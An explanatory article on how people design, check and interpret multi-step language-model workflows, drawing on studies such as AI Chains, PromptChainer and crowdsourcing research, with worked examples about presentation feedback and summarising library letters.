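# Human work in multi-stage prompting: designing, checking and interpreting the steps of a language-model workflow

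## What a multi-stage prompt is and where people enter it

Multi-stage prompting splits a task across several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions. A language model is a program that produces a plausible continuation of the text it receives, and that text is called a prompt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field's techniques and vocabulary, defines a prompt slightly more broadly, as any input that guides the output of a generative model. Its examples include a photograph of a sheet of paper with a sum on it, and a recording of a meeting with the instruction to summarise it.

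Most people use one prompt at a time. They type a request into a chat window, read the reply and, if they don't like it, type something else. To run prompts in series, someone has to prepare them beforehand, usually as prompt templates, which are prompts with a blank to fill in. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:" followed by a blank, where a program inserts each tweet in turn. In a prompt chain, the output from one prompt fills the blank in the next. The same model can answer every prompt in the chain.

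A *workflow* is a task that runs as a series of language-model calls, each with its own prompt, in which later calls use the output of earlier ones. A *step* is one of these calls, including its prompt, input and output. An *intermediate output* is what a step produces for the next step, and a *hand-off* is the point at which one step's output becomes another step's input. A single prompt has no hand-offs, so a person writes the request and sees the answer but cannot read or change anything in between. Splitting the task gives the model a narrower job at each step and gives people intermediate outputs that they can read and change.

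### Alex's presentation

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) draws on crowdsourcing for its idea of chaining prompts, since requesters had long split large jobs among separate workers. In a small example from the paper, someone who watched Alex give a presentation has written four blunt sentences about it: he could present better, his slides carry too much text, he wanders between topics with no clear structure, and he doesn't engage his audience. The task is to turn these into a friendly paragraph with one to three concrete suggestions for each of the three specific problems.

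Given the whole request in one prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not offer concrete suggestions for all three problems. The experiments used LaMDA, a Google model much weaker than current ones, so the failure is dated. The three-step version still shows clearly where the text goes.

The first step's prompt is "Split the feedback paragraph into a list of Alex's presentation problems." The model takes the four-sentence paragraph and returns a numbered list of three problems: the presentation has too much text, has no clear structure, and does not engage with the audience. At the first hand-off, a program splits the list into separate items.

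The second step runs once for each of the three problems, which keeps the suggestions for one from influencing those for the others. Its prompt is "Given Alex's presentation problem, the following is a list of suggestions", with the problem underneath. The three model calls are easier to count as one step because they share a prompt and do the same job. For "too much text", the model suggested more graphics and bullet points.

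At the second hand-off, the problems and suggestions both go into the third prompt, "Write one friendly paragraph to cover all the problems and suggestions for improvement." The output first tells Alex that his presentation was interesting, then turns to the faults. The original feedback is not included in this last step, so the step could not have restored a problem that the first step dropped.

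A person acts at seven points in this small job. They choose the steps, write each of the three prompts, read each of the two intermediate outputs, and judge the paragraph. This work involves three roles, and one person may fill all three. A *designer* sets up the steps, a *reviewer* judges their outputs, and an *interpreter* decides what the final answer supports.

| Point in the work | What the person does | Role |
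|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Decides that the job divides into splitting, suggesting and composing | Designer |
| Before the run | Writes three prompts, one for each step | Designer |
| First hand-off | Reads the list of problems against the original feedback | Reviewer |
| Second hand-off | Reads the suggestions and strikes or rewords the poor ones | Reviewer |
| After the run | Judges whether the paragraph is friendly and covers all three problems, then decides what use to make of it | Reviewer, then interpreter |

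The designer needs more judgement than the list of steps suggests. Handling the three problems separately assumes that they are unrelated. Wu and colleagues point out that this can go wrong, since a speaker who doesn't engage the room and also speaks too quietly would probably get better advice if the two complaints were handled together.

The reviewer has little to do at the first hand-off, where the task is to compare three items with four sentences. At the second, the work is partly a matter of taste. The interface in *AI Chains* lets a user edit any suggestion before the model writes the paragraph. In the paper's example, a user changes "read outlines" to "emphasize main points", a choice that no rule settles.

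The interpreter's part is easy to overlook in a job like this. The third prompt called for a friendly paragraph, and the model added that Alex's presentation was interesting, although the feedback contains no praise. Someone has to decide whether to send the compliment as a courtesy or cut it, because Alex may take it for what his audience thought.

### Gates, end checks and traces

Reading an intermediate output is a *gate* if the reader can stop or correct the output before the next step uses it. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word for a check by a program. One of its examples is a workflow that writes an outline, checks it against set criteria and only then writes the document. A person can also do the checking. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for building chains, which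 one study participant used to write stories. He had the model produce three outlines so that he could pick one and rework it before the model expanded it into paragraphs.

The right kind of gate for a hand-off depends on what could be wrong there. In Alex's case, a few lines of code could confirm that every problem has between one and three suggestions, but counting can't determine whether bullet points would improve a wordy slide.

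An *end check* is a check of the final answer only. Users of a single prompt do this anyway, since they have nothing else to check. It can be harder than it looks because the final answer is usually fluent. Wu, Terry and Cai print a sample output with their task, in which the advice to Alex is to use more graphics, pictures and white space. The advice on structure is that he needs a clear structure, which repeats the complaint without offering a remedy. A reader checking for tone could easily approve it.

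The *trace* is the record of plans, actions and intermediate outputs that a reviewer can read. *PromptChainer* can log the output of each step, so a user who dislikes the result can look for the step where it went wrong. If a problem were missing from Alex's paragraph, the user could check whether the model lost it in the first step or left it out of the prose in the third.

Two more terms are useful for longer workflows. A *block* is a run of consecutive steps that a person reviews once, at its end. For example, someone who reads only the suggestions and skips the list of problems is treating Alex's first two steps as a block. *Step reliability* is the probability that a step's output is correct when its input is correct. If the list of problems is wrong and the third step turns it faithfully into a paragraph, the third step has still worked correctly.

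Reviewers can accept a model's output when it is wrong (*overreliance*) or reject it when it is right (*underreliance*). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) illustrates overreliance with a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. An example of underreliance would be a reviewer who struck out "use more graphics" because a machine had suggested it. Researchers have studied underreliance less, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm.

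*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader definition of overreliance that also includes giving a model a decision it should not have had. In a workflow, the designer would make this mistake before any reviewer saw the output.

A reviewer at a gate has to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and act on the difference. A long run of correct approvals doesn't show that the reviewer is doing this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results without exercising any judgement.

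Multi-stage prompting also matters to researchers who study AI oversight, because they want to know how humans can supervise work that is too large for anyone to judge as a whole. Splitting the task into parts was an early proposal. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a summary of a thousand-page file is faithful, but many people can check one paragraph against one page. It is a separate question whether the whole must be sound if every part is.

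### Who chooses the steps

In Alex's case, a person chose the steps before the model ran. This is one of three arrangements in use, and the human work differs in each.

When a person fixes the steps in advance, they do most of the design work before the run. Anthropic reserves the word "workflow" for this arrangement, in which model calls follow predefined code paths, and contrasts it with "agents", systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Both are workflows in the wider sense of a series of dependent model calls. The designer of fixed steps knows how many hand-offs there will be and where, and so can decide beforehand which of them get a gate.

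The usual reason for chaining prompts has changed. Earlier guidance from Anthropic put accuracy first, because each subtask would get the model's full attention. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, states that they handle most multistep reasoning internally, and that explicit chaining is still useful for inspecting intermediate outputs or enforcing a particular structure. This is a vendor's account of its own products, given without figures. If it is roughly right, many of the people who still fix steps in advance do so to be able to inspect the intermediate outputs.

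In the second arrangement, the model proposes a plan and a person edits it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, through several versions of this arrangement. In one version, the agent drafts a plan and the user adds and deletes steps directly. The user also assigns the agent the reports to read and summarise, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. In a version where the agent has more autonomy, the user cannot edit the plan directly and has to ask for changes. For example, the user asks for no quantitative work until after reviewing the research questions, and the agent regenerates the plan without the quantitative step.

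The designer here starts from the model's draft, so designing becomes a kind of reviewing, which can be exacting. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with such agents, the system turned each main step of the plan into a single action. A step that contained two actions was therefore a defect, and the researchers taught participants the format before they began. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that 10 of its 13 participants went through the model's plan piece by piece and removed what they thought unnecessary before running anything. Of the 178 written comments participants gave as feedback, 169 told the model how to rewrite the plan. The group was small, but these participants did not treat the model's choice of steps as settled.

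Effort put into the plan might save effort later. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an interface where user and agent share a plan in ordinary language, hypothesizes that a user who has already agreed to the plan can watch its execution less closely. That could equally lead to overreliance, since a good plan does not ensure that the model carries out each step correctly.

In the third arrangement, the model plans and acts alone. Anthropic recommends such agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors. The agent may still pause at a checkpoint or when it gets stuck. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user becomes an "approver" and finally an "observer". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the approver as a user who need only step in when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve.

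The designer then writes only the request and sets limits, such as a maximum number of iterations or a list of actions that need permission. The reviewer gets a final answer and a trace whose length no person chose. With Alex's three steps, the reviewer knew in advance what a correct intermediate output would look like. Here, somebody has to read the trace to find out what the steps were before checking whether each was right. An interpreter who doesn't read it may not know what kind of work the answer is based on.

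Feng and colleagues argue that better models need not push everyone towards this third arrangement. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system's developers have designed it to run without its user, which makes it a design decision separate from the model's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Even if a model could rewrite Alex's feedback unaided, its developer can still make it stop after the first step, show three problems on the screen, and wait for someone to read them.

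## Deciding whether to split the task, and into what steps

Before writing any prompts, a designer has to decide how much work each one should do. Alex's feedback could go through a single prompt, as in the version that failed. It could go through two, one to find the problems and suggest remedies and another to write the paragraph. A designer who prefers small steps could use well over three, with separate prompts to discard weak suggestions, adjust the tone and check that no problem has been left out.

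Smaller steps make each prompt simpler. The prompt that asks for remedies for "too much text" doesn't mention tone, so the model has one instruction to follow instead of several that compete. The designer can also choose different settings for each step, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. When Wu and colleagues watched people make French flashcards with a chain, four of them raised the temperature for the brainstorming steps and lowered it for the translation. None of them did this when working in a single text box. The reviewer can also read and keep the output of each step. Once the list of Alex's problems is right, the designer can leave it alone and rewrite the next prompt.

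Splitting a task means that the designer has more prompts to write and must make each output suit the next step. Information can also be lost at every hand-off, because a step receives only what the designer passes to it. If the step that writes to Alex receives only a list of problems, it has no record of whether the original feedback sounded exasperated or mild. Passing everything to every step would solve this but bring back the long prompts that the designer wanted to avoid.

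### Twenty people, with and without a chain

The best-known evidence for chaining is the user study in the paper that introduced Alex. Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people through email lists at a large software company. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once without. Half rewrote the feedback for Alex, and half made at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both interfaces used the same LaMDA model. One showed a chain with its steps and intermediate outputs. The other, called Sandbox, was a text box where people could write a prompt, run it, edit the result and run it again.

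Two raters then compared each person's two results without knowing which was which. One preferred the chained result in 85% of cases and the other in 80%. People took 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 in Sandbox, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sandbox, about half of their runs repeated the previous one in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When they stepped in, they refined the model's existing text 77% of the time with the chain and 41% in Sandbox, where they more often threw the text away.

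The study compared a prepared, visible chain with whatever people could manage in a text box, so the 82% does not measure three prompts against one. Sandbox did not limit people to one prompt, and nine of the ten who rewrote Alex's feedback there worked in two stages, first getting suggestions and then merging them, as in the researchers' sample prompt for Sandbox.

Some of the advantage may therefore come from the researchers' choice of steps. Their flashcard chain began by listing the situations a traveller might meet, which made the cards more varied. In Sandbox, four of the ten flashcard makers wrote the English sentences themselves and used the model only to translate them. The chain gave them an idea they hadn't had, but a better single prompt might have done the same.

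The study also could not show whether people can design good chains, because the researchers had built both chains and asked participants to stick to them at first. At the end, 15 of the 20 participants suggested a change to the steps and 11 got one working, which is encouraging, but they were changing an existing chain rather than designing one from nothing. Nine people found the chains more complex than the text box, and four had trouble seeing how a change in one place would affect the final result. Wu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the participants would have divided the work differently.

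LaMDA dates from 2021, so the gain in quality is the finding least likely to carry over to current models. The finding that people edit more when they can see the intermediate text probably depends less on the model.

### Lessons from paid crowds

Designers faced the same choice of steps when the workers were people. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that sent a user's text to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who shortened or proofread it. The researchers' rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of the results from such open-ended tasks were poor.

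Some workers did as little as they could, such as one who inserted a single character when asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase strung together ten alternatives to the word "dominant" and left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also added errors, and one edit changed *Of Mice and Men* from a novel to a movie. Such errors get worse if the next worker builds on them.

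The researchers responded with a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify. One group of workers marks the places that need attention, another proposes rewrites for those places only, and a third votes out the bad rewrites. This split makes each job smaller, stops a worker who is fixing one phrase from changing the rest of the paragraph, and ensures that nobody has the final word on their own rewrite. The researchers decided where to divide the steps based on the mistakes they had seen workers make.

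Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, studied how much of this experience transfers to language models. They surveyed 107 papers on crowd workflows and prompt chains, then rebuilt three crowd workflows, including Find-Fix-Verify for shortening text, with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time.

The model needed smaller steps than people did. It performed better when the "fix" step was split into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting. It also tried to shorten phrases that weren't in the text, and it altered quotations. The researchers added a few lines of code to check that each phrase existed, that its replacement was shorter and that the quotations were intact. The original system didn't need to check quotations because its human workers knew to leave them alone.

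The "verify" step transfers less well from crowds to language models. When several people agree, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, because they bring different points of view. Repeated calls to the same model tend to give similar answers, so a designer who copies the crowd's voting step but gives every vote to one model gets much less independent judgement. The studies in the survey also disagree about whether a model can catch its own mistakes.

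Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues advise giving each step only the context it needs. In their story-writing chain, they tried to get new suggestions for plot changes by listing the earlier ones in the prompt as banned, but the new suggestions then seemed to follow the banned ones more closely. A separate step that compared each new suggestion with the old ones, without the story in its prompt, worked better. This was their impression from trial and error, and they did not test it systematically.

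### Chains against single prompts

The same researchers compared each of their three chains with a single prompt to the same model. The times and numbers of calls are averages.

| Task | Single prompt | Chain | Difference in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list of nouns into a tree of categories | 1 call, 24 seconds | About 18,900 calls, 44 minutes | The chain forgot and invented no items, and built a more detailed tree. Both misplaced items at similar rates |
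| Shortening a text | 1 call, 9 seconds | 127 calls, 105 seconds | The chain came closer to the longer target lengths but left some abrupt transitions |
| Writing a short story | 1 call, 22 seconds | About 2,400 calls, 24 minutes | The chain won the overall vote by 112 to 88 but trailed on coherence (97 to 103) and plot (93 to 107) |

The clearest gain is in the sorting task, where 84% of the single-prompt trees left out at least one item. The chain could not omit an item because a program put every item through the whole process. That gain came from ordinary bookkeeping and would probably persist with a different model. The story votes are much less decisive. The narrow margins for coherence and plot could easily be due to chance, but the researchers also found concrete faults. In one story, "she" referred confusingly to two different characters. In another, the time and place jumped because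 the chain had never selected one of the scenes for editing. The chain revised one scene at a time using a summary of the rest, and splitting a task into small steps risks this kind of loss of context.

A designer can also name the steps without separating them, by telling the model to find, fix and verify within one reply. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this for shortening text. The single reply took 44 seconds, less than half as long as the chain. Its accuracy on length followed the same pattern as the chain's but was consistently a little worse. At least some of the benefit of dividing a task seems to come just from spelling out the steps.

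*Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) makes the same comparison for summaries that the model drafts and then refines. The chain won 77 times out of 100 against a single prompt that listed the stages. The single prompt often produced poor first drafts, perhaps because a prompt that already asks for an improved version leads the model to write a draft with room for improvement. The models compared included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old.

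A more recent paper, *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025), compares a prompt chain with a single prompt for writing monthly digests of research. The chain groups a month's abstracts into five themes, writes a paragraph on each theme, then assembles a section with a short concluding analysis. The single prompt contained all three jobs, and Lazarev had refined it over several rounds. Both had to summarise the English-language education research published in July 2025.

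Lazarev ran the single prompt six times, and it failed three times. He ran the chain only once, and it succeeded. A chain that fails half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on a single run, so the comparison is not conclusive.

The printed prompts also specify different outputs. The single prompt forbids a breakdown by theme, while the chain's last prompt requires all five theme summaries followed by the conclusion. Two of the three failures were theme summaries with no final synthesis. If the chain ran with its prompts as printed, a fairly similar text would have contained most of what that last prompt required.

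When the single prompt succeeded, it scored close to the chain. On a 0 to 1 measure of overlap with a human expert's digest, the chain got 0.507 and the successful single-prompt runs averaged 0.486. Lazarev calls this margin modest and attributes the chain's advantage mainly to consistency, which can't be measured from a single run.

### When the task changes under way

All of these comparisons assume the designer can know the right steps in advance. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, object that fixed workflows constrain complex work because such work changes while people are doing it. Bernstein had also led the work on Find-Fix-Verify, which gives the objection some weight.

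Lazarev's digest shows how the problem can arise even in a routine job. The first prompt asks for five themes whatever the month's papers contain. If the papers fall into three groups, the model has to split some groups artificially, and the later steps will still write five confident paragraphs. Anyone can change the number, but someone first has to notice that it is wrong. The second step has no way to send the themes back.

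The designer can prepare alternative paths for cases that are easy to foresee. For the rest, the workers can decide what to do next. Crowdsourcing researchers also tried this, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the results. Workflows whose steps are decided during the work handle unusual cases better and need less planning. But workers sometimes wrote poor subtasks for one another, causing errors that spread or loops that never ended. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that errors become harder to foresee when nobody has defined the steps beforehand.

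Letting a language model plan its own work involves the same tradeoff. The model can drop the five themes as soon as the papers don't fit them, but the reviewer can't know the steps in advance.

### Which reasons survive better models

When these experiments began, the main argument for splitting tasks was accuracy, and better models weaken that argument more than any other. People designed some steps to work around the limits of a particular model. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, cut their stories from six scenes to four and worked from summaries because longer text would not fit into gpt-3.5-turbo. They expected that stronger models might change their advice about small steps. Anthropic likewise says that its current models rarely need explicit chaining for multistep reasoning.

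The comparisons above can't confirm or refute that claim, because most of them used models from 2023 or earlier and Lazarev does not name the model. A fair test would give a current reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in text before it answers, the same task both as a single prompt and as a series of steps. Both versions would ask for the same final output, and each would be run many times. Without such a result for the task at hand, a designer has little reason to assume that an extra step will or won't make the answer more accurate.

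Inspection is a stronger reason to split a task, because a person can't correct an intermediate output that the workflow never produces. But inspection takes work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) sets out an economic theory in which a firm can give AI several consecutive steps, here called a block, and have a worker check only the last output. In the theory, checking a block takes the same work however many steps it contains, so an added step requires no extra checking but lowers the chance that the whole block succeeds. As AI becomes more reliable, longer blocks become worthwhile and people check fewer of the outputs passed between steps.

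In their example, a data scientist has AI draft a report, and letting the AI run the analysis as well adds no work to checking the report. That seems optimistic, since more of the report could be wrong if nobody has looked at the analysis behind it. Firms still have an incentive to skip checking the analysis, so a firm may keep the steps but stop reading the output passed between them.

Two other reasons for splitting a task depend less on how often the model is right. One is to restrict what each step is permitted to see and do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that crowdsourcing designers sometimes limited what each worker could see in order to protect people's privacy. A workflow can limit model calls in the same way, so that the step that reads a patient's file can't send email and the step that sends the email can't see the file. The program that runs the prompts has to enforce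 these limits by withholding the data or the tool, because separate prompts alone are not enough. The limits are still useful with a more capable model because they concern what the model is allowed to do.

The other reason is audit, which means working out afterwards how an answer was produced. If Alex complains about the paragraph, anyone with the trace can see which problems and suggestions the model had to work with. A single call would leave the original feedback, the finished paragraph and perhaps some reasoning, but no separate list that the paragraph had to be built on. The trace can be worth keeping even if nobody reads it during the run.

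### Choosing the steps for one task

Suppose a public library plans to close an hour earlier and receives 60 letters about it. The staff want a one-page summary for the town council showing how many people object and why.

The designer should start with one prompt. A staff member reads ten of the letters closely, and the designer runs the prompt several times on all 60. If the totals differ from run to run, or the summary misrepresents the ten letters, splitting the task may improve accuracy. If the page is right every time, any further steps need a justification other than accuracy.

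The designer next decides what someone will want to inspect. A councillor may well ask where the number of objections came from, which a table with one row for each letter would show and the finished page would not. Each row would give the writer's position and reason, with a sentence quoted in support, so a person could quickly check it against the letter. The designer therefore writes one prompt that turns a letter into a row and another that turns the table into a page. A program can count the objections, so that step needs no prompt and there is one less source of error.

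Splitting this step further, into separate prompts for the position, the reason and the quotation, would triple its number of calls. The quotation also has to support the reason, so the model should produce them together. The designer also considers what information each step should receive. The letters contain names and addresses that the council doesn't need, and leaving them out of the table keeps them out of the prompt for writing the page.

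Before running the workflow on all 60 letters, the designer compares a few rows of the table with their letters to see what was left out. One writer objects to the earlier closing but would accept it if the library opened on Sundays. The table has no column for this condition, so the final page would count the letter only as an objection. Adding a column for other proposals fixes this and leaves room for points nobody expected.

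Finally, the designer runs the two-step version on the same letters, as many times as the single prompt, and asks for the same page. If the single prompt is just as accurate, the extra step is worth having only if the staff will check the table or keep it to answer the council's questions.

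## Writing, testing and maintaining the prompts

The library's workflow now has two steps but no prompts. Before writing the first prompt, the designer should write down what the step receives and what it must return. The first step receives one letter and returns one row of the table, and the description also has to specify how to fill in that row. The program that counts objections will miss a row marked "against" if it looks for the word "objects", so the designer has to specify the exact words allowed in the position column. The description should also cover letters that may take no position, and a letter that a couple may both sign but disagree in.

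A clerk would probably ask about the couple, but a language model usually produces a row anyway, so the designer has to decide such cases in advance. Each decision makes the instructions longer, however. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a study of requirements that prompts leave unstated, found that models met the stated requirements less reliably as the list grew, and that the decline was greatest in smaller models. This is some evidence for keeping steps small.

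Most prompt writing is trial and error. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers who had built prompts into software. The developers usually began with a plain description of the task, ran it, and added an instruction for whatever went wrong. One had asked for explanations of code that a sixth grader could follow. The explanations were too long, so the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations got shorter.

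Once the prompt looks about right, the designer tests the step alone by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the specification. Programmers call this a unit test. One developer in the interviews tried three or four examples by hand and later ran 50 to 100 cases. To test a later step alone, the designer needs a stand-in for the earlier step's output, called a mock. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends using mocks to steer a conversation into a branch the developer wants to test. At the library, the designer could type out a table with half the reasons missing and check what the second prompt produces from it.

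An integration test runs two or more steps together, with real outputs passing between them.

### Building chains in PromptChainer

Participants in the Alex study used a finished chain. In their later paper on PromptChainer, Wu and colleagues studied people building their own. Over three months, they heard how two software engineers and three designers had managed without a tool, then watched them use early versions of one, and three difficulties came up.

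One difficulty was the model's versatility. People had to learn what it could do and convert its output, which could take any form, for the next step. Another was that a small edit to a prompt could change the kind of output it produced. If a step that used to return short phrases starts returning a numbered list, the next step can't use it and the whole chain may break. Ordinary program code has a fixed "signature", which states what goes in and what comes out, but a prompt has nothing so stable. The last difficulty was that a poor output from one step could spoil everything after it, and people couldn't see what had caused the original mistake.

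PromptChainer draws the chain as boxes joined by lines. A box can hold a prompt, ordinary code or a connection to an outside service such as YouTube. Clicking a box opens a panel for editing and testing it.

To help with versatility, the tool has a gallery of examples to copy and ready-made boxes for common conversions. One example prompt returns a numbered list, which a ready-made box can split into items. To keep edits from breaking the chain, the tool matches the names of a box's inputs to the blanks in its prompt. Renaming a blank from "user" to "sentence" also renames the input. The tool matches only the names, so the model can still return a list where the next step needs a phrase.

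To find and fix errors that spread through the chain, users can test one step on its own examples, run the whole chain and see what each step produced, or pause the chain to correct an output before it passes to the next step.

Four people then tried the tool, three designers and one developer, all at Google and all with at least a little experience with prompts. They spent half an hour preparing, which included watching a ten-minute tutorial, choosing a task and drafting the prompts, and then had an hour to build the chain while thinking aloud. All four finished, and their chains averaged 5.5 boxes. One chain sorted the features of a product into "high end", "discount" and "generic", and sent each kind to a different prompt to write the description. Another person, who wanted ideas for summer activities, built one step to generate activity ideas for any season and another to filter them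 for summer, so that the filter could be swapped later.

One participant laid out empty boxes for the whole plan before filling any in. The other three worked on one box at a time, but only one of them tested each box carefully before moving on. Once their chains were complete, all four ran the whole chain first and then looked for the faulty box. Most also substantially changed prompts they had prepared before the session. Wu and colleagues suspect that seeing the steps interact changed what people wanted from each one.

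In the clearest example, the man who wrote stories wanted his story to finish with "The End", so he had the outline step add it as the last point. The next step wrote a paragraph for every point, and for this one it wrote "The End The End The End." He took the line out of the outline and, with some help, added code that put it after the finished story.

The study is useful for its detailed account of what went wrong. It can't show how common such problems are, because it involved four colleagues who had already drafted prompts for tasks they picked themselves. It also can't show how much the tool helped, because no one built the same chain without it.

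### Why a step can pass alone and fail in the chain

In the story about "The End", neither prompt was faulty. The outline step added the line and the paragraph step expanded every point, both as instructed, so a unit test of either prompt would have passed.

A more ordinary cause is format drift, in which a step still does its job but returns the result in a slightly different format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial with several versions of Claude in which models added explanations to what should have been code alone, wrapped their output in an extra layer of data, or wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A person would often find such output perfectly good, but a program that requires a particular format may stop. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and, where available, a structured output mode that guarantees the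 format. In the library's table, that mode would guarantee a position column, but not that the position in it was the writer's.

Missing context is harder to catch because the workflow keeps running. The story chain also wrote each paragraph separately, and the story began with a character called Morris who hated eating flies and ended by hinting that nothing tasted as good to him as flies. Either paragraph would have seemed fine on its own. At the library, the first step might give one writer's reason as "the bus". The row looks fine to the designer, who has read the letter and knows that the only evening bus arrives after the new closing time, but the step that writes the page does not receive the letter.

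A prompt can also fail on inputs the designer never tried. People who make up test inputs tend to make up tidy ones, while the previous step may return an empty cell or a reason in Polish. One developer told Liang and colleagues about a prompt that seemed really good but turned out to be terrible on a different set of inputs. The best test inputs for a step are therefore real outputs from the previous step, including the worst ones.

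Teams have a further problem when two people edit neighbouring prompts at once. One developer told Liang and colleagues that two changes could each work well but produce a terrible result when merged, and nobody could explain why. She had begun dividing the work differently with her colleagues, and felt rushed to get her change in first so that somebody else would have to deal with the merged result.

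### How people write prompts, and how long it takes

These were experienced programmers. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched 10 end users build chatbots by writing prompts. According to Liang and colleagues' summary of the study, the users tried whatever occurred to them, did not test systematically, and wrote prompts that did not generalise.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) followed 16 people who used a model for help with software. At least one thought it worked like a search engine. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants also called the prompting guidelines they had received unnecessary, because they could work faster by trying again. The models were older and the groups were small. A current model may well handle a clumsy request well, but it still can't identify the cases the user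 forgot to test.

The figures on how long prompt writing takes are patchy. In *PromptHive* (2024), subject experts writing prompts for teaching material took between 1 and 17 tries to reach a final version, with most taking three to six, in 90-minute sessions. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) reports a median of 32 seconds between submissions in logs from a prompt-editing platform, including the model's response time. That is too short to read many outputs, so these users were probably judging each edit by one or two results.

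*Less Is More* (2026) reports on a mobile app with a small language model running on the phone. Work on prompts took roughly 30–40% of the AI-related development effort. Revising the design took about five days, and the paper estimates that one or two would have been enough with hindsight.

Each of these figures covers either single prompts or one project. No published study appears to have measured how long it takes to write, test and maintain a whole multi-step workflow. The PromptChainer sessions come closest, but they produced prototypes and ended after an hour.

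### Keeping the prompts working

Prompts keep changing after they go into use. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 30% of the changes added something and only 9% removed anything, so prompts tend to grow. Since longer lists of requirements have been found to reduce accuracy, some of these additions probably made models less likely to follow the existing instructions.

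Edits can also leave a prompt contradicting itself. One prompt had the model write code in chunks of 400 lines and ended with a request for the next 400. A developer changed the first number to 150 but forgot the second. The researchers confirmed 15 contradictions, and there may have been more, since they only reviewed cases that a model had flagged. In a workflow, the two numbers could easily be in different prompts, where nobody would read them together.

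Developers often leave little record of their prompt changes. Only 21.9% of the commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were no more informative than "Update prompts". When Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented changes had worked, they found usable tests or example inputs in 7 of 101 projects.

Later work suggests that prompts and multi-step behaviour are still under-tested. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Prompts appeared in around 1% of the tests, while more than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflow code, which give predictable answers. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) likewise found that conventional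 software tests dominate and that tests of multi-step behaviour are much less systematic.

Companies may test more in private, but perhaps not much more. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people running deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams. In 79% of the surveyed systems, people wrote the prompts by hand or with a model's help, and only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and giving different versions to different users and comparing the results.

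This makes them vulnerable when the model changes. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and meant rewriting many prompts. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade would break their workflows. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured the effect across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but behaviour got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. For example, a designer who relied on the old model to put dates in the British order without being asked might find that the new one doesn't.

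*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) shows that a new model version can score higher on average while failing on cases the old version got right. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would fail, so the designer has to rerun the cases the old version got right.

Programmers use regression testing to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, drawn from important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, a prompt template or the underlying document collection changes. Because the wording of an answer may change, the tests look for new factual errors, leaks of private data and similar breaches. Some vendors let customers stay on one version of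 a model, so the designer can at least choose when to update and retest.

A single failed test may mean little. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a piece of database code that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change by the vendor, but it could equally be chance, because a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero (*Chronicle*, 2026). Repeating each test a few times helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

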